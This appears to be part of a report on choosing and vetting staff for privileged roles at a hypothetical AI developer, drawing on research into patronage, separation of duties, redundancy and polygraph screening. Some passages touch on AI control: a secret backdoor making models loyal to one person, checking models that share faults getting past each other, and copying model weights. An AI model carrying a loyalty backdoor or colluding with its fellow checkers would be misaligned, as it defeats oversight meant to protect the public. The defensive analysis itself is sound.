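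The model assumes that a supervisor's liking for a worker is unrelated to ability and that she gets nothing back from the worker. In *Favoritism*, Bramoullé and Goyal instead treat favouritism as an exchange in which members of a group favour one another and divert benefits from everybody else. They find that this is easier to sustain in a small, homogeneous group. A dozen researchers who have followed each other from one laboratory to the next might be such a group. Penalising one manager would deter favouritism less there, because her friends could return the favour later. *Theorizing Favoritism* (2024), a review of research across several disciplines, notes that employees still perceive favouritism after many years of organisational policies meant to eradicate it.

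### Why a chief might want a worse deputy

A leader who fears betrayal may choose less competent people on purpose, while a manager with favourites ends up with them as a side effect of helping her friends. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin model a ruler who knows that plotters may later try to recruit the deputy he appoints. Gehlbach, a political scientist, credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

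The deputy's ability matters because an able deputy can tell which plots will succeed. Suppose, to use simpler figures than the paper's, that 30% of plots are strong. A deputy gains 10 by joining a strong plot, loses 10 by joining a weak one, and gets 0 by staying loyal. A less able deputy can't tell strong plots from weak ones, so he expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 from joining and always stays loyal. An able deputy joins the strong plots and so betrays the ruler in 30% of cases. The two may have the same character and differ only in their ability to judge plots.

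The ruler cannot easily offer more than the plotters, because he can reward loyalty only if he survives. In Egorov and Sonin's model, weak and vulnerable rulers therefore have the most reason to appoint mediocre subordinates. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be and has prospects elsewhere. A subordinate whom the next ruler would gladly employ has less to fear if the current one falls.

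Sonin himself called the theory a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). He said such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

Several of its assumptions fit a company badly. A chief executive who loses a power struggle does not usually go to prison. Courts can enforce her promises to a deputy after she has left, so rewards for loyalty need not depend on her keeping the job. A company with mediocre senior staff will also lose business to competitors.

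However, a chief executive can still lose her job over what a subordinate tells the board, a regulator or the press. An evaluator who can recognise a dangerous test result is therefore valuable to the company but a threat to an executive set on releasing the model. That executive would be safer with an evaluator who could not tell a bad result from a good one. She has no such reason to want a bad training operator, whose mistakes would visibly ruin expensive runs. The theory is therefore most worrying for evaluators and release approvers, because their failures may stay hidden for months and the public may need them to do what the executive regards as betrayal.

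AI agents could remove the trade-off between ability and loyalty. An executive with a highly capable agent that obeyed only her would no longer depend on able people who might refuse. Stix and colleagues imagined an extreme version of this, in which a secret backdoor makes a series of models loyal to one person.

### When two approvers count as one

Biased appointments also weaken the controls that come after them. Suppose that someone at Tarnside asks to copy the model weights for a bad reason, and that each of two approvers would wrongly say yes with probability *p*. If their errors have a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, both approve with probability

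*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance of a double error between unrelated approvers. The second is the covariance of their errors, since a yes-or-no event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrongly approve | Chance that one errs, given that the other has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

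At a correlation of 1, the company has paid for two approvers and has the protection of one.

It can therefore be worth choosing a less skilled second approver to get more independence. If the first approver wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, adding an outsider who wrongly approves 20%, but whose errors are unrelated to the first approver's, means that only 2% of bad requests pass both. Adding a colleague who wrongly approves only 10%, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first approver's, lets 5.5% through. A company that ranks candidates by their individual error rates will appoint the colleague, even though the outsider would let fewer bad requests through.

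Two allies of the same executive may act independently until she pressures them. Suppose she pressures both to approve 5% of bad requests and they always give in, while each independently approves about 5.3% of the rest by mistake. Each approver still has an overall error rate of 10%, but both wrongly approve about 5.3% of bad requests, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. This correlation understates the problem, because she chooses which requests to intervene on, and requiring two signatures gives no protection against those.

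Two copies of one AI model have the same faults, but they may not always make the same errors, because the company can give them different instructions or evidence and a model's answers usually vary somewhat at random. Those differences help less against a deliberate attack. *Schneider on Security* says that physically separate components of a replicated computer system tend to fail independently, but that an attack that compromises one replica would probably work on the others too. Similarly, a malicious request that gets past one copy of a checking model is likely to get past the next. Tarnside could estimate the correlation between the checkers' errors by planting requests it knows are bad and counting how often both checkers approve them, although this would miss attacks that its testers had not thought of.

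Two approvers also block more legitimate work than one. If each wrongly blocks 5% of sound requests and their errors are independent, the company blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of sound requests. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it blocks about 7.4%. More independent approvers therefore catch more bad requests but also block more sound ones.

Suppose one request in a thousand is bad. With these error rates, and ignoring the approvers' time, adding a second approver is worthwhile if granting a bad request does at least about 530 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Copying the weights of a leading model would easily meet that condition. Many routine prompt edits probably would not, which is a good reason to reserve two-person approval for a short list of actions.

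### Principles for dividing access

Computer scientists faced the same problem when many people first began to share one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles, reasoning that since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, designers should try to make the flaws fewer and less serious. University teachers still use the list, and Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, reproduced the original pages in his lecture slides. The right-hand column below applies each principle to an AI developer:

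| Principle | Meaning | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | An auditor can read the whole list of permissions in an afternoon |
| Fail-safe defaults | Nobody has access until someone grants it | A new agent starts with no credentials |
| Complete mediation | Check authority at every access | An employee who changes teams loses the old access at once |
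| Open design | Do not rely on attackers' ignorance of the design | The company publishes its approval rules and keeps only the keys secret |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | Two people must approve a copy of the weights |
| Least privilege | Give each user and program only what the job needs | An agent that reviews code cannot merge it |
| Least common mechanism | Share as few components as possible | Two checking agents run on different models |
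| Psychological acceptability | Make the safeguards easy to use correctly | Urgent approvals take minutes, so staff do not look for a way round |

The argument for fail-safe defaults explains why access tends to grow. People who are wrongly refused access complain and someone fixes the mistake, but wrongly granted access may go unnoticed because normal work carries on. Tarnside's approvers will hear about many of the sound requests they block and very few of the bad ones they approve, so they will feel pressure to be lenient whether or not that is wise.

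Saltzer and Schroeder described the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design violates one, it deserves a careful review to make sure that the resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. They also left room for discretion in individual cases. Their glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A simple modern example would be requiring a written justification that a colleague has to read.

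Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism still thrived. He thought practitioners had largely abandoned simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability, partly because customers pay for new features and modern networks have no single point that can check everything. Those losses matter for AI agents because an agent may work for hours on permissions that someone checked at the start, and Smith notes that ignoring a change of permissions is especially risky for long-running processes.

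Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) defined separation of duties more exactly. Military computer security had concentrated on protecting secrets, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error. The paper proposed that staff change important records only through approved procedures, and that different people carry out the different parts of a transaction. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. At Tarnside, a reward designer who had approved a scoring program could not use it to train a model.

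Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records, and later writers argued over how strict the rules should be. A small office may need the same clerk to prepare some payments and issue others, which is safe as long as nobody issues a payment they prepared. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), described a widely used commercial product that separated duties sensibly but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules, so a company can break the rules without being insecure.

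For AI agents, the harder problem is deciding what counts as a different party. A system that only compares account names will accept approval from a second agent that runs on the same model as the first, or even from an agent that the first one started. Tarnside would have to record which model each agent runs on and who instructed it, and refuse pairs that match. The same reasoning applies to people who owe their jobs to the same executive, although a company may be reluctant to write that down.

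Clark and Wilson acknowledged that collusion defeats separation of duties, and suggested choosing at random who performs an operation. Suppose two of Tarnside's five release approvers are allies. If the person seeking approval can choose who signs, the allies can sign every time. If the company instead draws two names at random, it will draw both allies one time in ten on average, because there are ten possible pairs.

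### When more guards mean less security

After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could backfire in three ways. An added guard might cause the failure he was hired to prevent, for instance if he is an insider threat. Each guard might do less because he expects the others to be watching, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer might take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

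The insider problem means that adding guards can eventually increase risk. Suppose that in any given year outsiders have a 1% chance of attacking a site, each guard independently has a 50% chance of stopping them, and each guard has a 0.1% chance of turning thief. With one guard, the combined risk is about 0.6% a year. With three, it falls to about 0.42%. With six, it is back above 0.6%, because the extra guards barely reduce an outside risk that is already small, and each one is another possible thief.

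This applies directly to any post whose holder can do harm alone, including that of an AI agent that a company authorises to monitor other agents and gives wide access to do so. It does not apply in the same way to a second approver whose signature is required alongside the first, since that person cannot release anything alone.

Shirking threatens both arrangements. Suppose a lone approver wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, but each of two approvers relaxes and wrongly approves 30%. If their errors are independent, both will approve a bad request 9% of the time, which is hardly better than the lone approver. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 19.5%, and the company would be safer with the lone approver. Two approvers would have less chance to rely on each other if each had to write down what they checked before seeing the other's answer. Human approvers may be especially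 tempted to relax when they know an AI model has already checked the request.

Others have disputed how much follows from Sagan's argument. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare machine parts that do not affect each other's performance, and said that the same issues arise in almost any decision about how many people to assign to security- or safety-critical tasks. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and that planners should start by assessing the risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Failures caused by the guards themselves could make the system backfire, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation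 did not cause backfiring. The simulation started from Sagan's own hypotheses, so it tests whether his reasoning is consistent but cannot show how often real guards behave that way.

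## Experiments and natural experiments on appointments

By the earlier calculation, whether a test or a manager would choose Tarnside's next weights custodian better depends on how often the manager has a favourite among the candidates and how badly she chooses when she does. Nobody seems to have measured either at an AI developer. Economists have measured something similar in colonial governments, town halls, schools, hospitals and a navy, by finding cases where the method of appointment changed for some people or posts but not for others. They call these cases natural experiments, because events produced roughly the comparison a researcher would have set up on purpose. In most of these studies, rules worked better than discretion. The exceptions matter as much, because they show what discretion needs to work.

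### Who gets the job

Until 1930 one British politician, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, decided who governed each colony. The Warren Fisher reform of that year gave recruitment to an independent board, although the minister still gave final approval. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) studied how ties to the minister affected all 456 governors of 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966. Xu counted a governor and minister as connected if they both had hereditary titles, both went to Eton, both went to Oxford or Cambridge, or shared an ancestor. The family link could be up to 16 steps long, so some connected pairs may never have met.

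Connected governors might also have been more capable than the rest, which would make a simple comparison unfair. But ministers stayed in office for only about three years on average, and each change in London gave some serving governors a tie to their superior and took one away from others. Xu could therefore compare the same governor's pay with and without a tie. Governors earned about 10% more while they had one. Each post carried a fixed salary, so the extra money came from moving to a larger and better-paid colony. The advantage disappeared after 1930.

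Favouritism can also survive in a system that formally relies on exams. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, matched Brazilian employment records for 1997–2014 with people who had run for a local council or donated to a local campaign. They compared supporters of winning and losing mayoral candidates in elections decided by less than five percentage points. Chance largely decides races that close, so the two groups should have started with similar prospects, and their earlier careers did look alike. Over the next four years, 22.5% of the losers' supporters had a public job. The winners' supporters were 10.5 percentage points more likely to have one, a 47% increase.

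The advantage varied a good deal with the type of job:

| Type of public job | Share of the losing side's supporters holding one | Extra for the winning side's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 2.8% | 5.3 points |
| Lower-level office job | 5.0% | 3.1 points |
| Skilled frontline job, such as teacher or nurse | 9.4% | 1.2 points |
| Less skilled frontline job, such as driver or cook | 4.9% | 1.3 points |
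| Any job that requires a competitive exam | 15.7% | 3.3 points |
| Any job that does not | 6.8% | 7.2 points |

Backing the winner nearly tripled a supporter's chance of a managerial post. Any company that tests its junior applicants but fills its senior posts by judgement risks similar favouritism in its senior appointments.

Exams reduced the advantage, but the winners' supporters were still 21% more likely to hold a job that required an exam. Colonnelli and colleagues mention reports of local officials giving candidates the answers in advance, swapping papers afterwards or altering the list of successful candidates. Part of the effect may have an innocent explanation, because people may apply more often when their own side is in office.

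Colonnelli and colleagues doubt another possible explanation, that mayors hired supporters because they knew their strengths. Supporters who had recently switched parties gained nearly as much as loyal ones, supporters of the same party in neighbouring towns gained almost nothing, and people tended to lose their jobs when their party lost the next election. The job losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because a new mayor with his own supporters to reward might dismiss good and bad employees alike.

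The least competent of the winner's supporters gained the most. This is the study's weakest finding, because Colonnelli and colleagues judged competence by education and past private-sector pay, and neither measures how well anyone did the job. They also acknowledge that Brollo and colleagues, who studied ordinary party members instead of candidates and donors, found no significant evidence of this pattern.

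### How well the appointees did the job

Governors did their jobs worse while they had a tie to the minister. They served six-year terms, and some had a change of minister partway through, so Xu could compare the same man in the same colony with and without a tie. While he had one, he raised 4% less revenue a year, granted more exemptions from import duties and spent about 11% less on public works. The revenue gap also vanished after the reform. The published version, *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018), reached the same conclusions, and *The costs of public sector patronage*, in Microeconomic Insights, repeats the salary and revenue figures.

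The comparison involves the same man in the same post, so poor selection cannot explain the 4%. Xu's explanation is that a governor who expects the minister's favour has less to gain from good results. Ties can have the opposite effect where promotion requires both a tie and good results, because a tie then gives an official more reason to work hard. Xu cites research by Jia and colleagues in which Chinese officials with connections to the Central Committee performed better.

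The revenue result depends on few cases, because only 15% of the 729 appointments included a change in the governor's ties. The reform also happened only once, at the start of the Great Depression. Xu's method removes the effects of shocks that hit every colony alike, but it cannot rule out that something else in the 1930s affected connected governors differently from unconnected ones.

The finding about effort may matter more for privileged control than the finding about salaries, because it suggests that a tie can reduce effort even when the appointment was sound. Tarnside could choose an excellent evaluator and still get careless work from her if she knew the chief executive would protect her.

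In Mexico, the old system's weakness was mainly whom it selected. The teachers' union in effect chose most new state schoolteachers, and retiring teachers commonly proposed their own successors. In one national survey, a third of teachers thought that posts were frequently sold. From 2008 the states filled some vacancies by a standardised exam and the rest in the old way, so both kinds of teacher started in the same years. In a preliminary draft, *Rules Rather Than Discretion*, Estrada (2014) compared pupils' scores in small rural secondary schools that received exam-selected teachers with scores in those that received the union's choices. Going from a staff with no exam-selected teachers to one made up entirely of them was associated with a rise of 0.45 standard deviations in a school's maths score and 0.37 in Spanish. If school scores follow a bell curve, the maths gain would move an average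 school from the 50th percentile to about the 67th.

The maths estimate was imprecise, and the schools did not receive teachers at random. Committees of officials and union representatives sent the union's choices to better-off places. Estrada relied on scores in the two groups of schools having moved in parallel for five years before the teachers arrived. However, he had only one year of results afterwards, and the schools that got exam-selected teachers started lower, so some of them may have been catching up anyway. The published version, *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (Estrada, 2019), still found that the union's choices performed considerably worse.

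A later nationwide reform required rule-based hiring of teachers. *Rule–based civil service* (Bedoya, de Hoyos and Estrada, 2023) found that the reform raised new teachers' cognitive skills, mainly at the bottom of the range. Keeping out weak candidates in this way is more useful than attracting outstanding ones when one bad appointment can do great damage.

Evidence from Chile supports the case for competition. A reform there introduced competitive recruitment for the heads of public hospitals. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025) found that the reform cut hospital deaths by 8%, and that a change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. According to Columbia Business School, they used data from more than 180 hospitals and the records of every public hospital manager from 2005 to 2019. The reform reached hospitals at different times, so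 they could compare hospitals that had changed with others that had not (Otero and Muñoz 2022, an earlier draft).

Under the new system, people who had studied management replaced doctors with no management training, and the gains came from hospitals that recruited better managers. But Muñoz and Otero point out that the reform also raised pay. Higher salaries might have attracted trained managers under the old system too, so we can't attribute the whole 8% to competition.

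Robertson (2026), in *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, studied British India between 1846 and 1885, when the civil service there replaced patronage with competitive exams. District officers appointed by exam performed better than those appointed by patronage. The two groups joined in different years, so the comparison depends on separating the exam's effect from other differences between the generations. Xu's data excluded India, so Robertson's study is a fairly independent check on his conclusion.

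### Managers who overrule a test

Many companies let managers ignore the results of job tests. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied this practice at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. One version of the paper reports that 131 locations adopted a job test at different times, and that new workers stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who overruled the test's recommendations more often hired workers who left sooner.

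If managers overruled the test mainly because they had noticed something it missed, their exceptions should have turned out well. Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers were often biased or mistaken. The data do not show which, and the remedies differ. A company can stop a biased manager from judging her friends, but that rule would not correct an honest, overconfident manager, because she will misjudge strangers too.

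Length of stay is a crude measure of quality. A manager might sensibly prefer a quick worker who will leave after a year to a slow one who will stay for three. Managers who often overrule the test may also run unpleasant workplaces, which would drive out good and bad employees alike. The result is still a reason to make managers record why they are overruling a test, and to check later how the people they hired as exceptions performed.

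### Where discretion worked

The strongest counterexample comes from the Royal Navy. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu collected the battle records of more than 5,800 officers promoted between 1690 and 1849, and found that those with family ties performed better than those without. The admirals in charge of promotions varied widely, and some used their discretion badly, but enough of them chose well that the connected officers performed better overall.

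An admiral may know far more about his nephew than about a stranger. In their column on the research, Voth and Xu suggest that such private knowledge could let him choose the most capable of his relatives. He could also promote an incompetent one and then protect him. The difference was unusually easy to see in the navy, since a captain either captured enemy ships or did not. In most engagements, the British captured about seven ships for each one they lost.

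Voth and Xu's later paper, *Legacy on Deck*, complicates this account. It reports that the sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers did. They may have learned seamanship at home and so would have done well whoever promoted them. Separating the effect of the admirals' insight from that of the officers' upbringing is the hardest step in this research. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the possibility that connected officers received better ships.

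Discretion can produce tolerable results even when the people using it are corrupt. *Jobs for Sale* (Weaver 2021) studied a health bureaucracy in a developing country where successful applicants paid bribes averaging 17 months' salary. The Center for Global Development likens the process to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays his bid. Yet the people who bought posts were about as good, on the qualities Weaver could observe, as those a merit-based system would have chosen.

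The explanation lies in who could afford to pay. Suppose that ten people apply for a post, and that the one who ranks highest on some characteristic gets it. If that characteristic has a correlation *r* with fitness for the job, and both follow bell curves, the winner's expected fitness is about 1.54*r* standard deviations above the average applicant's. With invented correlations, the results are:

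| What decides the appointment | Correlation with fitness | Winner's expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A good test | 0.5 | 0.77 above average |
| Bribes, where richer applicants tend to be better | 0.3 | 0.46 above average |
| A lottery | 0 | Average |
| Bribes, where richer applicants tend to be worse | −0.3 | 0.46 below average |

Weaver found that the correlation between wealth and quality was usually positive in this bureaucracy. Where it was negative, health services suffered. The sample was small (339 applicants, according to Weaver's *Online Appendix for Jobs for Sale*), and measures of observable quality may miss the dishonesty one would expect of somebody who has just paid a large bribe.

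This result should not reassure an AI developer, because the highest bidder for the post of weights custodian would probably be someone who planned to sell the weights, or a government that wanted them. Making the post an unrewarding chore, as the theory of favouritism seemed to recommend, has a similar drawback. The keenest volunteers for a dull job with access to the weights may include people with a hidden reason to want it. Tarnside would do better to assign people to the post in rotation than to ask for volunteers.

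In Kolkata, Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral*, could set the chooser's incentives themselves. Of the employees in their sample, 45% had already helped a friend or relative get a job with their current employer. They recruited people for a paid laboratory session that included a cognitive task, then let randomly selected participants refer someone they knew for a later round. Some participants were paid according to how well the person they referred did.

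In its summary of the experiment, *Leveraging Social Networks for Job Referrals in India*, the research centre J-PAL reports that participants with high performance pay were 7 percentage points less likely to refer a relative and 8 points more likely to refer a coworker. J-PAL also reports that participants who had done well on the task could pick out able people, but did so only when their own pay depended on it. Those who had done badly showed little ability to find good candidates, even with that incentive.

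The experiment has the cleanest design of these studies because the researchers assigned the incentives at random. Its weakness is that the job was a short task with a score at the end. A participant who passed over a cousin deprived him of much less than a manager would by denying him a career.

Even well-meant referrals can leave good candidates out. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder found in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women* that men in a Malawi recruitment drive referred few women, although they could find qualified women when asked to. A company that fills sensitive posts through its staff's friends may therefore end up with people who resemble one another, which makes a second approver less independent of the first.

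### What carries over to high-risk posts

A governor who grants too many tax exemptions costs the treasury a little every year, whereas a weights custodian may do excellent work for six years and then copy one file. Average revenue, test scores, hospital deaths and length of stay would not show which method of appointment admits fewer custodians like that.

A direct study would need a very large sample. Suppose one selection method leads to serious misuse by one role-holder in a thousand each year, and a better method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 47,000 person-years under each method. Tarnside has 160 people in privileged roles, so it would take almost 600 years to provide enough data for both methods.

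The exams also measured competence rather than trustworthiness. Mexico's tested cognitive skills and knowledge of the subject and teaching methods, and a dishonest person can do well on all of these. Greater skill may even make a weights custodian more dangerous, because a disloyal person could do more harm with it. Evaluators and release approvers, however, can fail simply by not recognising a dangerous result, so the evidence that rules bring in more competent people is more useful for choosing them than for choosing custodians.

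The findings about ties carry over more easily because they concern the people who choose, not the kind of harm that follows. British ministers and Brazilian mayors used their discretion to help people connected to them, and an AI executive has similar temptations. Under the British reform, candidates applied and went before an independent board, which still had to use judgement rather than a formula. The reform is therefore evidence for changing who decides, at least as much as for fixed criteria. This is useful for an AI developer, which may have too few candidates for a specialised post to build a reliable test.

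The conditions under which discretion worked would be harder to copy. The navy could count captured ships, and the Kolkata researchers could score a task on the same day. Suppose Tarnside pays a manager a bonus if the custodian she recommends causes no serious incident within a year. If the risk of an incident is one in a thousand with a careful choice and one in a hundred with a careless one, she will collect the bonus 99.9% of the time if she is careful and 99% of the time if she is careless, so the bonus gives her almost no reason to be careful. It would work better if it depended on something frequent, such as how many planted errors her candidate catches.

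A manager's private knowledge could still help to exclude candidates. She may know that a candidate with an excellent test score once lied about a failed experiment. Tarnside could let her object to a candidate who has passed, but not admit one who has failed, because wrongly rejecting a good engineer usually does far less harm than admitting a thief. She could abuse this power by objecting to every rival of her favourite, so someone with no tie to any of the candidates should review her reasons.

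The Brazilian exams show that a rule of appointing people by exam needs protection against cheating. Cheats would be more determined on a test for a high-risk post than on one for a municipal job, and some might have help from inside the company. Managers with candidates taking the test should not be able to see the questions beforehand or change the marks afterwards.

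## Screening tests and long-running vetting programmes

The exams in Mexico and British India brought in more capable staff, but a capable person can still misuse access. Psychologists have studied how well tests predict good work for about a century, but they know much less about predicting misuse. Misuse is so rare that most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate screen will be innocent. Organisations that guard nuclear weapons and reactors therefore keep checking people for as long as they have access.

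### Predicting good work

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For years employers relied on Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of the evidence. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reworked that evidence and concluded that earlier summaries had overestimated the validity of many methods, typically by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale, had the highest validity. Integrity tests, which ask about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking or measure traits such as dependability, were about as valid as ability tests.

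| Method | Validity in the 1998 summary | Revised validity | Chance of picking the better of two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60% |

The last column uses the revised figures to show how likely each method is to pick the better of two randomly chosen candidates. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, this probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π for a method with validity *r*. A coin toss would pick the better candidate 50% of the time.

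The invented test we compared with Tarnside's manager was right 70% of the time, which would require a validity of 0.59. A structured interview would be right 64% of the time, so it would be more accurate than the manager only if one of her favourites was a candidate in more than about half of cases. But her own 80% accuracy in ordinary cases would require a validity of 0.81, which looks far too generous. Sackett and colleagues estimate the validity of ordinary unstructured interviews at 0.19, which means being right 56% of the time. A manager who judged no better than that would be less accurate than a structured interview even if she had no favourites. One who has worked beside both candidates for years presumably does better, though it is hard to say how much.

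Psychologists still dispute how large the revision should be. An employer sees only how well the people it hired perform. If a company hires nobody who scores below 80 on a test, its staff will have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict little even if it kept out many poor workers. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier summaries did this too freely, because many of the studies tested employees whom the company had already hired by other means.

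*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) restated the case and drew several replies. Critics answered that the other hiring methods probably screened out low scorers too, so leaving out the adjustment understates the value of ability tests. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023) notes that an interview is a method, whereas ability is a trait that interview questions can measure. Ranking the two therefore doesn't show an employer which traits to look for.

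The dispute may not matter much for Tarnside. If everyone on the shortlist has already passed demanding courses and interviews, their ability scores will be close together, and another ability test will separate them poorly whichever side is right. A larger limitation is that these figures concern overall job performance rather than honesty. Researchers also often measure performance using supervisors' ratings, which can be affected by favouritism.

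### Why most people flagged are innocent

Suppose Tarnside screens all 2,000 of its staff, two of whom are malicious. The screen catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the two malicious staff and 199.8 of the 1,998 honest staff, so fewer than 1% of the roughly 201 people flagged will be malicious.

More generally, suppose that a share *q* of staff are malicious, and that the screen catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *e* of the rest. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is

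*sq* / (*sq* + *e*(1 − *q*))

When *q* is tiny, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more offenders. Even if Tarnside's screen caught both malicious employees every time, the chance that a flagged employee was malicious would still be only 1%. To raise that chance to 50%, a screen that catches 80% of malicious employees could flag no more than about one honest person in 1,250.

A second screen of the same accuracy, given only to the people flagged, would leave about 21 of them, 6% of whom would be malicious. A third would leave about three, one of them probably malicious, but by then the company would have mistakenly cleared almost half of all malicious staff. These figures also assume that the screens' errors are unrelated. An honest but nervous person may fail every test that responds to nerves, just as two approvers with the same blind spot will miss the same bad request.

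A flag from a screen like this might be an acceptable reason to give the post to someone else, but not to accuse the person flagged. Among the 1,800 or so who pass, the share of malicious people falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,500. Tarnside has only 160 privileged posts, so it could fill them all with people who pass. About 200 honest people would be wrongly flagged. The harm to them is modest if they miss one posting, but severe if their colleagues start to treat them as suspects.

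### The polygraph

The polygraph, which records signs such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions, has had an unusually thorough review. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The results depend on where the examiner sets the pass mark:

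| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | About 40 | About 5% |

The polygraph's sensitive setting fails 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches, and its lenient setting misses eight of the ten spies. Tarnside's imaginary screen tested a workforce with the same proportion of malicious people and also caught 80% of them, but it wrongly flagged 10% of honest staff, compared with 16% for the polygraph at its sensitive setting.

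Real screening is probably less accurate than these tables assume. Much of the evidence on polygraphs comes from investigations of known events such as crimes, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). In those investigations, the examiner can ask a specific question, such as whether the suspect took the money. A screening examiner has to ask something vaguer, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest engineer who once talked too freely about work may not know whether the truthful answer is yes. The National Research Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

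Polygraphs may be useful even if they are inaccurate, because people sometimes make admissions during the test and others may behave better if they expect to be tested. Both effects depend on people believing that the test works, and a spy who has read the research may not believe that.

In October 2006, the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using polygraphs as a general screen for applicants and existing staff (Cumming 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). The debate continued, and the options in the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still ranged from abolishing polygraph screening to expanding it.

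### The Human Reliability Program

For its most dangerous posts, the department relies on repeated review by several people who know different things about the employee. Its Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with large quantities of weapons-usable material, and it replaced two earlier schemes in 2004. The rules, in the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program*, are detailed enough to follow one person through:

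1. The candidate must hold a "Q" clearance, the department's equivalent of Top Secret, and sign releases that let officials collect and share information about them.
2. A doctor examines the candidate, and a psychologist gives a written test and an interview. The supervisor reviews the candidate's conduct, and a security specialist reads their file. The candidate also takes drug and alcohol tests and must not have used a hallucinogen in the previous five years. Some posts require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may still include a polygraph.
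3. An official decides whether to certify the candidate, and must resolve any doubt against them.
4. Once in post, the person takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, with no more than two hours' notice. They must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any worrying behaviour by certified colleagues. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before returning to normal duties.
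5. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove them from these duties at once, block their access to the material even under escort, and notify the programme's management within 24 hours.
6. Management tells the person in writing within five business days. After looking into the concern, officials can reinstate the person, require treatment or another step first, or revoke the certification.
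7. A person who loses certification has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing.
8. Everyone else goes through the reviews again and must gain recertification within 12 months. The written psychological test returns every third year.

Supervisors watch for deceit, repeated money trouble, hostility towards colleagues, unusual stress and broken safety rules, among other signs. They might notice an intern's anger over computing resources, which allegedly led to the sabotage at ByteDance.

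One supervisor can suspend an employee, but more senior officials decide on revocation. To limit the harm a spiteful supervisor could do, the programme does not treat a temporary removal as grounds in itself for stopping someone's pay, and it requires two supervisors or managers to agree before anyone takes a drug test on suspicion. A supervisor who protects a friend by saying nothing is harder to stop, although the random tests and the medical review do not depend on her.

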